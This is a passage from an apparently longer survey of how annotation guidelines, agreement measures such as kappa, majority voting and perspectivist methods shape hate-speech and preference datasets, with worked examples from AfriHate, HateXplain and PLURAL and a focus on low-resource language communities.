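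They divided the survey into 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about matters of fact, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. Two researchers classified the groups independently and agreed on about 80 per cent before settling the rest. Dropping the questions about personal practice has consequences, since a bereaved person's religious practice might be the best guide to what comfort they want.

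For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the respondent's answers and demographic details. It wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one reply the respondent would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. A second step expanded the replies to normal chatbot length. Everything is in English. If a respondent thought bribery justifiable, the data includes arguments for it, because Agarwal and colleagues chose to leave decisions about such values to whoever trains a model.

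They trained a small Llama model separately for each of five countries and tested it against another set of cultural scales, based on a survey of managers. Training reduced the average distance from a country's profile by from 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). In a direct comparison for India, data based on invented personas cut the error by 7 per cent and the same amount of survey-based data cut it by 18.1 per cent, so real survey answers evidently add something to what a model can make up.

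However, nobody in the survey judged a model's reply. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes that the World Values Survey uses scales of agreement, whereas preference training needs ranked answers to a request. A mother may tell an interviewer that children should be obedient and still want practical help, without a lecture on discipline, when her son won't do his homework. The model has to guess how her general view applies, and it is instructed to take sides. This is a serious worry because Zhang and colleagues found that scales that separate countries in a survey failed to do so when people chose between chatbot answers.

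Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan whether the trained models' answers or the original model's were more typical of their country's values. Evaluators chose the trained models' answers about 66 per cent of the time, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. Because the question was about typical values, evaluators could choose an answer they personally disliked. The researchers also selected 36 prompts on which the trained and original models differed most. The comparison helps to show that training changed the values in the answers, but it provides little evidence of how often users would notice or welcome the change.

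The trained models also differed less than the countries do, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone kept 30 per cent, which suggests that the training method loses much of what is in the data.

For small languages, the more basic problem is that PLURAL represents countries. Zimbabwe is the only African country in the first release, and its 100 respondents can't represent each of its language communities. The researchers also couldn't find enough evaluators in Zimbabwe or Malaysia on the platform they used, so nobody there checked the results. PLURAL would be more useful to a community project as a source of draft scenarios and contrasting answers, which speakers could rewrite in their own language and judge.

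### Fixed definitions and personal opinions

Guidelines determine whether annotators use their own judgement or someone else's. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which require annotators to apply one definition, for instance of hate speech, whatever they personally think, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for their own view. Annotators for Community Alignment worked under descriptive guidelines and were told to ignore what they thought the company might value.

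Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. The results show how much the guidelines alone can change:

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
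| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the high agreement in the second row must come mainly from the detailed guidelines. If a community project reports a kappa of 0.78, readers need to see its guidelines before concluding that speakers share a view of what is hateful.

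Annotators who received the short definition disagreed with each other as much as those who gave their personal opinions, and about much the same posts. Projects with little time can easily mistake the definition for a common standard, but the resulting labels neither apply one rule consistently nor come from a survey designed to measure opinion.

Prescriptive guidelines are right when someone has the authority to set a rule and needs annotators to apply it consistently. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers of each language labelled tweets according to Twitter's policy at the time, so their personal views of the policy would have been irrelevant. People can also object to specific parts of a written rule, which they can't do when an annotator's standard is private.

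Descriptive guidelines suit most preference data about norms, because the aim is to find out what speakers want, but they require more people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, far more than most low-resource languages have. A project with 15 contributors learns only what those 15 people think, which is still useful if it describes them accurately. The task format can also limit what annotators express. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) points out that descriptive tasks still tend to consist of reading an item and picking a category. It proposes asking annotators about relevant experiences before they label anything, an idea so far tried in a preliminary study of 104 people.

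Organisers have reasons to prefer fixed rules even when they want annotators' opinions. According to *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), pressure for clean labels leads designers to write guidelines that minimise disagreement and to choose tasks on which annotators will agree. Those tasks tend to matter less to society. If a project's guidelines define politeness as using the formal pronoun, the project could report excellent agreement on whether an answer is polite because of that definition.

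When a project does need a fixed rule, annotators can help write it. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts on online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, used prescriptive guidelines but revised them with its annotators. The researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements, and the annotators then relabelled earlier items under the new rules. This probably produced better rules than the researchers would have written alone. But the project kept only the latest labels, which don't show the original disagreements, although keeping both versions would take almost no extra work.

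Contributors may still have little say over what happens next. Peter and Devlin cite an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. The company adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for, although it acknowledged that the public's list and its own had little in common. A language community with no contract and no control over the data is in an even weaker position. Its members should at least approve the guidelines before labelling starts and know who can change them.

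It also helps to record which rule led to each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. If speakers later reject a rule about, say, joking insults between cousins, the project can find the affected labels and redo only those.

A community project will often need both kinds of guidelines, in separate tasks. Annotators can follow fixed rules on spelling, factual errors and private information, and give their own opinions on respect, offence and advice. If the project asks only whether an answer is "good", nobody can tell whether an annotator rejected it for its grammar or for its view of marriage.

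## Telling error from difference in judgement

Annotators can disagree even when they share a clear task. Suppose one of three annotators marks a remark about a neighbouring clan as hateful, and the other two mark it as harmless. She may have pressed the wrong key or misunderstood the definition of hate. The remark may be ambiguous, since the post doesn't show whether the writer was teasing a friend. Or the annotator may belong to that clan and have heard the same words before a fight.

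*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a review of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the task, the text and the annotator. It lists both careless mistakes and values under the annotator. For a community project, grouping mistakes with unclear instructions is more practical, because both produce labels that need correcting. An ambiguous post needs more context, and a judgement that reflects someone's values or experience should stay in the data. The causes also interact, since ambiguous wording gives an annotator's background more influence over how she reads a post.

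According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), low agreement may result from a vague task, several valid readings or inconsistent annotators. Low agreement alone isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause.

### Measuring agreement

Observed agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by luck. Two people who each mark 5 per cent of posts as hateful at random will agree on about 90 per cent of them. Kappa corrects for this:

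κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator chose each label. Free-marginal kappa assumes that someone guessing would choose every label equally often, so chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels.

Suppose two annotators read 100 posts, each calls 20 of them hateful, and they agree on 80:

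| | Annotator B: hateful | Annotator B: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: hateful | 10 | 10 |
| Annotator A: not hateful | 10 | 70 |

For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For free-marginal kappa, chance agreement with two labels is 0.5, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Cohen's kappa compares this pair with two people who each flag a fifth of the posts at random, while free-marginal kappa compares them with two people who toss a coin for each post. Cohen's kappa, the lower figure, gives a better warning about the hateful posts, because the two annotators flagged 30 posts between them but agreed on only ten of those. It is less useful when one label is very rare. If each annotator flagged two posts and they chose different ones, they would agree on 96 per cent of posts, but those four disagreements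 would put kappa just below zero. Projects should therefore publish observed agreement and the frequency of each label, so that readers can work out either kappa.

### Agreement in AfriHate

AfriHate shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Muhammad and colleagues collected tweets posted between 2012 and 2023 in 15 African languages. Twitter's search tool supported only Amharic and Tigrinya of these, so the team also searched by keyword, place and account. Native speakers suggested keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to submit more through an anonymous form.

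No annotators were available on the usual crowdwork platforms, so the team trained native speakers, between three and 11 per language, and appointed a native-speaker lead for each language to check quality. Three or four annotators labelled each tweet "hate", "abusive or offensive" or "neutral", and recorded the target of hateful tweets, such as an ethnic, political or religious group. The majority decided the final label, and ties among four annotators went to "hate".

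Muhammad and colleagues reported free-marginal kappa and released the individual labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) later reported Cohen's kappa for 12 of the languages and the share of tweets on which all annotators agreed.

| Language | Annotators | Free-marginal kappa | Cohen's kappa | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 80% |
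| Zulu | 3 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Igbo | 6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 81% |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 76% |
| Twi | 3 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 75% |
| Algerian Arabic | 7 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 76% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Amharic | 11 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 53% |
| Oromo | 9 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 53% |
| Xhosa | 3 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 69% |
| Swahili | 5 | 0.55 | – | – |
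| Somali | 7 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 36% |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 45% |

The two analyses don't always cover the same tweets, which is probably why Cohen's kappa is higher for Yorùbá, Moroccan Arabic and Tigrinya. But for Twi the totals differ by only two tweets, so the drop from 0.75 to 0.48 must come almost entirely from the change in measure.

The two published kappa figures for Twi, 0.75 and 0.48, differ because the labels are uneven. In the Twi data, 84 per cent of tweets are abusive, 11 per cent hateful and 5 per cent neutral. All three annotators agreed on about 75 per cent of tweets. If they split two to one on the rest, any two of them agreed about 84 per cent of the time. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at a third, which gives roughly the published 0.75. But people who guessed in proportion to the actual labels would agree 72 per cent of the time, and using that as chance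 agreement lowers kappa to about 0.42. The published 0.48 is a little higher, presumably because individual annotators used the rarer labels more often than the final labels suggest. Kinyarwanda has a more even mix of labels, so its two figures are almost the same.

Native speakers gathered the Twi tweets by hand, looking for hate and abuse, and 84 per cent of the tweets had "abusive" as their final label. Annotators could often agree just by calling nearly every tweet abusive, so the agreement score of 0.75 is weak evidence that Twi speakers share a view of where abuse becomes hate.

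Selection also affects the comparison between languages. In eight of them, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. Free-marginal kappa averages 0.73 for those languages and 0.58 for the other seven, and Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high agreement in Hausa and Zulu to this selection. The number of annotators varied too. Three people labelled everything in Kinyarwanda and Zulu, while Somali had seven annotators and Tigrinya eight. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that Somali speakers are more divided about hate than Zulu speakers, because the Somali tweets may have been harder to label and the annotators more varied.

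### Finding out why annotators disagree

Giving annotators some of the same items again after a few weeks shows how much disagreement is random. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time. If two people each repeat their own label only 75 per cent of the time, 75 per cent agreement between them is no sign that their values differ. If they agree only 60 per cent of the time, the 15-point gap needs an explanation.

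In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators scored some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators. The disagreement between annotators was therefore partly noise and partly stable differences in judgement. They were judging pictures, and nobody knows whether the gap would be wider for questions about respect or religion.

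An annotator who consistently differs from the others may still be making a mistake, since someone who misunderstood the definition of hate in May will probably misunderstand it in October. Control items with one clear answer can reveal such misunderstandings if each item tests a particular rule. For example, if the guidelines limit hate to attacks on groups, a project might include an insult aimed at one politician. An annotator who marks it as hateful may not have understood the rule. If she gets such items right but still differs from the others on contested posts, the disagreement is more likely to reflect a difference in judgement.

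Written reasons provide more detail. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of English sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and to give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had chosen it rejected all their own reasons for it.

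By that test, 37.6 per cent of the pairs had at least one error. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected when reviewing their own work. But the pairs still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each, so much of the variation remained. When the researchers kept only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. On a question about values, that last step would be another majority vote. A project that wants to keep minority views should let annotators withdraw their own labels but not each other's.

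The method is slow. The four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per pair between them. They were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, so writing reasons came easily. Annotators who reread their work alongside others' reasons may also change their minds out of politeness. A small project could try this on 50 contested items, with spoken reasons, and ask annotators to review their own reasons before hearing anyone else's.

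Some differences are visible without any extra labelling. In one round of *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two who had worked on earlier rounds. The new annotator marked 66.7 per cent of items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0 and 24.7 per cent, and exact agreement fell to 39 per cent. One person with a different threshold evidently caused most of the drop. The percentages don't show whether the new annotator misunderstood the task or noticed stigma that the others had stopped seeing. To find out, the organisers of a similar project would have to go through some of the items with all three annotators.

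Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested whether such habits are regular enough to predict. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. A standard model given only the text predicted individual labels with an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 (both missed cases and false alarms lower F1). The score rose to 66.8 when the model could also learn how readily each annotator used each label, and to 72.8 when it could learn how each annotator responded to different features of the text. The larger gain suggests that annotators differed in how they read particular content, as well as in how often they saw moral themes.

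*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a case study that separates item difficulty from annotators' stable tendencies. Item difficulty alone could not explain the disagreement, and some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. This is evidence against treating disagreement as random noise. But a model can predict disagreement that comes from habitually misreading the guidelines just as well as disagreement that comes from a moral outlook.

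### The line between hateful and offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo argue that disagreement between annotators reflects their values. They analysed HateXplain, an English-language dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test portion, annotators disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6 per cent), all three annotators considered the post harmful but differed over whether it was hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators have different thresholds for hate, and report that changing how a classifier learns from the labels did not overcome these differences.

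The percentage alone is weaker evidence than it looks. On the other 57.4 per cent of disputed posts, at least one annotator saw nothing wrong. Annotators also disagreed most about posts finally labelled "offensive" (67.9 per cent, against 50.5 for hate speech and 35.5 for normal), but that label lies between the other two. If harm forms a scale, small random errors will cause the most disagreement in the middle, even among people with identical values.

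The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. For each pair of annotators who chose different labels for one of the 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1 per cent of pairs. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but still chose different labels, which makes careless reading an unlikely explanation. However, one of the two could have misunderstood what counts as hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post are too few to separate values from noise.

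A dataset of Amharic tweets shows a similar pattern in a language with far less data. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, Ayele, Jalew and colleagues (2024) had five people label each tweet. All five agreed on 49 per cent of the normal tweets, 38 per cent of the hateful ones and 31 per cent of the offensive ones. The 11 annotators came from different ethnic and religious backgrounds, but all had a master's degree or were studying for one. Their disagreements show that educated speakers find these categories hard to tell apart, but not how other speakers would label the tweets.

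*Multilingual HateCheck* suggests the opposite. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) built it to test hate speech classifiers in ten languages, including Arabic and Hindi. A native-speaking expert in each language wrote short statements meant to be clearly hateful or clearly not, and three crowdworkers labelled each of the resulting 36,582 test cases. The guidelines were prescriptive and defined hate as abuse aimed at a protected group.

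At least two of the three annotators contradicted the expert on 0.73 per cent of the Italian statements, 4.88 per cent of the Hindi, 7.05 per cent of the Arabic and 21.22 per cent of the French. The experts reviewed these cases and attributed the vast majority to annotators not following the guidelines. Annotators often confused hate with general abuse, or marked insults against unprotected targets, such as politicians, as hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues found much disagreement over a similar distinction, so some of what looks like a difference in values in HateXplain could be confusion about definitions.

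The experts had written the statements and the intended answers, though, so they were not neutral judges. The definition of protected groups broadly followed Western law, and an annotator who thought it too narrow would have been counted as mistaken. The company that supplied the annotators provided no background details beyond their native language, so nobody can check whether the French annotators had anything else in common. Because 88.6 per cent of the statements came from templates filled in with different group names, one misunderstanding could recur many times.

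The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. *Multilingual HateCheck* used clear-cut statements and a fixed rule, which left little room for annotators' values to affect the labels. HateXplain used real posts, many of them borderline. A community project will probably have both kinds of disagreement, in proportions that depend on its posts and guidelines, so it can't rely on a figure from either study. It should review a sample of its disputed items with the annotators, and have someone who didn't write the guidelines decide which labels were mistakes.

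### Whether demographics predict judgements

If disagreement came mainly from group differences, organisers could recruit a few people from each group and predict what the rest would say. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this idea in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations, and sentiment by 2,614 people in the United States. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, then added the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, or both.

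Demographic details improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but each person's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For people who were not in the training data, demographic details barely helped. Most of the improvement came from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. The model had learned to identify individuals by this combination, and had learned very little about how groups such as older women rate politeness.

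This doesn't prove that groups judge alike. The study used four broad categories in one country, and its results concern what one kind of model could learn. Orlikowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which demographics helped more than identification numbers did. Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence. In one study they cite, community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They also report that demographics often explained little in less socially charged tasks, such as judging word similarity.

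In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for group differences in how annotators rated four English datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic language. Their statistical model accounted for some annotators being generally stricter and some texts generally worse. After that adjustment, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself in the two datasets they analysed in full. Some effects did appear for certain kinds of annotators reading certain kinds of text. For instance, older annotators' ratings depended more on the presence of hateful words than younger annotators' did. The method is designed to discard small or uncertain effects, so it may have missed some real ones.

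Many patterns were unreliable even with thousands of annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the 4,309 annotators of one international dataset into two similar halves, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, Egyptian annotators' ratings had a distinctive link with abusive words in only one half. In another dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to find texts with slang and misspellings less hateful, but this was probably because they happened to receive more of those texts. Small projects can avoid this last problem by assigning items at random, but they will still have too few people to establish most group effects.

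These studies provide almost no direct evidence about low-resource language communities, where clan, caste or region may matter more than the demographic categories used on American forms. For now, it is safest to assume that one young woman's labels are poor evidence of what other young women would choose, even if she fills a demographic quota.

### What three annotators can reveal

Organisers can use disagreements among three annotators to find badly written rules, posts that need context, and an annotator whose threshold differs from the others'. With repeat labelling and control items, three annotators are also enough to find many careless or confused labels.

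Three annotators reveal little about how a whole community would judge a post. If speakers split 70 to 30 over a post, three chosen at random will all agree 37 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the post will look uncontroversial. All three may even share a minority view. If only 37 per cent of speakers find a post offensive, three random speakers will still all call it offensive about 5 per cent of the time. When one annotator dissents, nobody can tell from her label whether a twentieth of the community shares her view or half of it does.

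Labelling more tweets doesn't solve this. The Twi collection has at least 11,700 individual labels, but they come from the same three people, who were not a random sample. More labels from them would show more precisely how those three judge tweets, but not how anyone else would.

A project with more speakers available could have two or three annotators label most items and 50 people judge a shared set of 100 contested ones. The shared set would need 5,000 labels, fewer than half as many as the Twi collection. If the 50 people were a random sample and 70 per cent of them chose one answer, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. A project with only three annotators can publish their separate labels, if they consent, and describe the results as the judgements of three people.

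## Combining judgements: majority labels and perspectivist methods

Most projects settle disagreement by majority vote. Suppose 30 per cent of speakers find a certain kind of joke offensive, and a project draws three speakers at random to label each such joke. The minority view wins when at least two of the three hold it, which happens 21.6 per cent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). With five speakers per joke the figure falls to 16.3 per cent, and with 11 it falls to 7.8 per cent. A project that pays for more annotators to make its labels more reliable will therefore end up with fewer labels that reflect the minority view.

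The minority gains little from the votes it wins, because they depend on who happened to label each joke. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels can be inconsistent, with one sentence marked as hate speech and a similar one not. In this example, if separate groups of three label two nearly identical jokes, the jokes will get different labels about 34 per cent of the time. In a classifier's training data, the minority's objections will look like random noise.

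Projects in low-resource languages often have the same few people label all the data. In seven of the 15 AfriHate languages, the same three annotators labelled every tweet, and in Yorùbá the same four did. In 25 of the 40 datasets that Belay and colleagues analysed, nearly all of them in African languages, the same three to five people labelled everything.

With a fixed group of three, the view that 30 per cent of speakers hold no longer wins about a fifth of the jokes. It wins all of them or none:

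- There is a 34.3 per cent chance that none of the three holds the view, so it never enters the data.
- There is a 44.1 per cent chance that exactly one holds it. It then loses every vote, but anyone who has the disaggregated labels can still find it.
- There is a 21.6 per cent chance that two or three hold it, and it becomes the majority label throughout the dataset.

These figures assume that the project picked its three annotators at random. If they are friends who always agree, the chance that none of them holds the minority view rises to 70 per cent, and the chance that the minority view determines the majority labels rises to 30 per cent.

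### Who wins a tie

Majority voting with an even number of annotators also needs a rule for ties. Muhammad and colleagues mention only majority voting in their account of AfriHate. Belay and colleagues report that two-two ties occurred in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá, and that the rule was to choose "hate" over the other labels.

Suppose 30 per cent of speakers would call a tweet hateful and the rest would call it neutral. With four randomly drawn annotators, at least two will choose "hate" 34.8 per cent of the time, which is enough for that label to win under this rule. If ties went to "neutral", "hate" would need three votes and would win 8.4 per cent of the time, about a quarter as often.

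Breaking ties in favour of "hate" makes sense if missing a threat is worse than flagging a harmless tweet, but speakers may not agree that it is. In four of the five languages (all but Yorùbá), politics was the most common target of the tweets finally labelled hateful. Some of those tweets may have been harsh political criticism that split the annotators evenly. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models trained on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, which limits the harm, but later users of the data may not know about the tie rule.

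How a project selects items can also affect the vote. For the eight AfriHate languages in which annotators preselected the tweets, Muhammad and colleagues say this initial judgement counted as an extra label, so those tweets presumably started with one vote against them.

### Votes on preferences

Preference data has a similar problem. In the example of the bereaved user, a 70 to 30 split in favour of the religious answer gave it a score about 0.85 higher than the secular one. A model that picks the highest-scoring answer will then give the religious one every time. It would do the same after a 51 to 49 split, when the gap is only 0.04.

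Taking a majority vote before training widens the gap. If three randomly drawn annotators judge each comparison and the project keeps only the majority's choice, the religious answer wins 78.4 per cent of comparisons and the gap grows to 1.29. With five annotators, it grows to 1.64. If the same three people judge every comparison and at least two of them always prefer religious comfort, every recorded comparison favours it. Widening the gap then always improves the reward model's fit to the data, so only the developers' settings limit it.

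### From one truth to many perspectives

Researchers had long assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement among annotators as error. Xu and Jurgens cite Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) as an early challenge to this assumption for items labelled by crowds of online workers.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) turned such criticism into a general approach with two forms. In weak perspectivism, a project collects many people's labels but then reduces them to one per item. In strong perspectivism, it keeps all the labels when it trains or tests a model. Later papers usually cite the published version as Cabitza and colleagues (2023).

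The weak form suits questions with a right answer that individuals often miss. One of the paper's examples is grading ovarian cancer slides, where agreement between pathologists had a kappa of only 0.25. More opinions should help there, because all the pathologists are looking at the same tumour. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a question with two possible labels, so that a majority can be statistically significant. One of the methods they list discards any item without such a majority.

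That method would be a poor choice for norms. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, at least ten of 12 annotators must agree. If speakers are split 70 to 30, 12 randomly drawn annotators will reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time, so the project would discard about three-quarters of the items with such a split.

Later papers define weak and strong perspectivism differently. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines the weak form as assuming that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, and the strong form as accepting several valid answers that depend on the group. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, take the strong form to mean training a separate model or representation for each annotator. Even Basile and colleagues describe copying an item once for each label it received as the easiest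 strong method, but list it as weak in their table. If a project is described as perspectivist, readers therefore need to check which labels it kept and how it used them.

### One small set of labels

This invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Posts 1 to 4 tease villagers about their accent in almost the same words, and post 5 is a plain insult. Annotators A, B and C live in a town, and D and E live in villages. Three of the five annotators labelled each post.

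| Post | A (town) | B (town) | C (town) | D (village) | E (village) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fine | fine | – | offensive | – | fine |
| 2 | fine | – | fine | – | offensive | fine |
| 3 | – | fine | fine | offensive | – | fine |
| 4 | – | – | fine | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| 5 | offensive | – | offensive | offensive | – | offensive |

The townspeople accepted all the teasing they read, and the villagers objected to all the teasing they read. Post 4 has a different majority label from posts 1 to 3 only because both villagers labelled it.

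One way to improve on a simple vote is to weight annotators by reliability, which Xu and Jurgens trace to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. In a simplified version, the software starts from the majority labels and counts how often each annotator matches them. A and B always do, C does three times out of four, and D and E do half the time. Someone who is right half the time on a two-way question is no more informative than a coin flip, so D and E get no weight. C's label then decides post 4, which becomes "fine". In the next round, D matches only on post 5 and E never matches, so the software starts treating their labels as evidence for the opposite answer.

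This procedure works well against careless annotators, but it also discards the view of D and E, who are perfectly consistent, because they are outnumbered. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer method, NUTMEG, that estimates competence and the correct label separately for each demographic group. NUTMEG would preserve the villagers' view here, although with only two villagers it could hardly distinguish a careless one from a careful one.

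### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. Posts 1 to 3 are labelled 67 per cent fine and 33 per cent offensive, and post 4 is labelled the reverse. During training, the model predicts a probability for each answer, and the penalty is larger the further its predictions are from those shares. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one of their hate speech classifiers this way.

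Because posts 1 to 4 are so similar, the model will learn roughly the average of their labels. Five of the 12 labels are "offensive", so it should predict about a 42 per cent chance of that label for each post. Training on the majority labels would have given 25 per cent, since the majority chose "offensive" for only one of the four posts.

Soft labels record how many annotators were in the minority but not who they were. As with a single reward score, nobody can tell whether a community is split into opposing camps or its members are unsure. The minority's view is lost again if the finished classifier reports only the more likely label, which is still "fine". A developer can avoid this by flagging any post for which the minority's label has a probability above, say, 30 per cent. But someone has to choose that threshold, and it favours one side, as AfriHate's tie rule does.

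A project can create soft labels from just the number of annotators who chose each label, so it does not need to reveal which annotator said what. Three annotators per post are enough to train a model, but with two possible labels, the share of annotators choosing either one can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

### One output per annotator

Another approach is to predict each annotator's label. A shared part of the model processes the text, and each annotator has a small output layer. Training on D's label for post 1 adjusts the shared part and D's output layer but leaves the other output layers unchanged. The trained model can then predict how all five people would label a new post, or how D would have labelled post 2, which she never saw.

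This method can keep the villagers' view intact, but the result also depends on how the outputs are combined. Suppose the model is given a new joke about village accents. The three town outputs each give it a 10 per cent chance of being offensive, and the two village outputs each give it 90 per cent. The average is 42 per cent, so the model labels the joke "fine" and the villagers are outvoted again. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the outputs this way in their own experiment, and acknowledge that doing so can erase minority views that individual outputs have learned.

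A project can report the five predictions separately or let users choose whose judgement to follow. A community radio station with mostly rural listeners might use the village predictions to filter its messages. The developers would still have to set a default for users who make no choice.

Every label must carry a code for the person who gave it, and each annotator must label enough items. Muhumuza and colleagues created outputs only for the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts each. Annotators with fewer posts had no output of their own, so the results could not show their particular way of judging.

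Small projects may meet this requirement more easily than large ones. Ignatev and colleagues compare HS-Brexit, in which six people each labelled all 1,120 tweets, with a dataset in which 819 people labelled an average of 14 items each. Like many community projects, HS-Brexit has few annotators but many labels from each. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, report that three of the six annotators were Muslims and first- or second-generation immigrants to Britain, and the other three were researchers with a Western background.

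Ignatev and colleagues worry that a separate model for every annotator requires too much computing, so they train a small network that takes an annotator's code and generates the adjustments that adapt a shared model to that person. Other methods represent each annotator by a short list of numbers, which, as Xu and Jurgens explain, lets a model handle thousands of people who each supply a few labels. Computing is a minor concern for a project with five annotators. Its bigger problem is that these methods help it predict those five people's opinions but not anyone else's.

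### Clustering annotators by agreement

Belay and colleagues group annotators who tend to agree and then model the groups. Their method needs no demographic information. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the items that both labelled.
2. Calculate how well the two agree on those items. Belay and colleagues use Cohen's kappa where each item has one label.
3. Sort the annotators into clusters, so that those who agree most end up together.
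4. Take a majority vote within each cluster, and bring in an extra annotator if it ties.

In the example, A, B and C agree on every post they share, and so do D and E, but C and D agree on only one post in three. B and E share no posts, so the software can't compare them directly, but the two camps are still obvious.

The number of clusters is harder to choose. Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of labels on any item, which is three here, and prefer an odd number so that the clusters can't tie when they vote on the final answer. But the example has two camps, so the software must split one of them. Whichever camp it splits, townspeople or villagers, has two clusters and wins the final vote. The answer can therefore change even if every annotator's labels stay the same.

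Clustering annotators helps most when their contributions are uneven. Eleven people labelled a Nigerian Pidgin dataset for sentiment, but one labelled 46.3 per cent of the items and another only 3.9 per cent. Modelling each person separately would leave some with very little training data. Belay and colleagues grouped them into clusters of three, three and five people, which supplied 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 training labels. Even the cluster with the fewest labels had more than the least active annotator. However, voting within a cluster discards any disagreement among its members.

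When the same people label every item, Belay and colleagues treat each annotator as a separate cluster, so their method groups no one. This makes it unusable for most of the datasets they studied and for nearly any project with three annotators. A project with ten could use it if it gave each item to three or four of them and made sure that every pair shared a few dozen items. Those shared items would need to include contested ones, because two people who agree only on plain insults may still belong to different groups.

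### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (2022) gives developers a direct say in whose judgements count. It proceeds as follows:

1. Each annotator answers a short survey about characteristics such as age, gender or politics.
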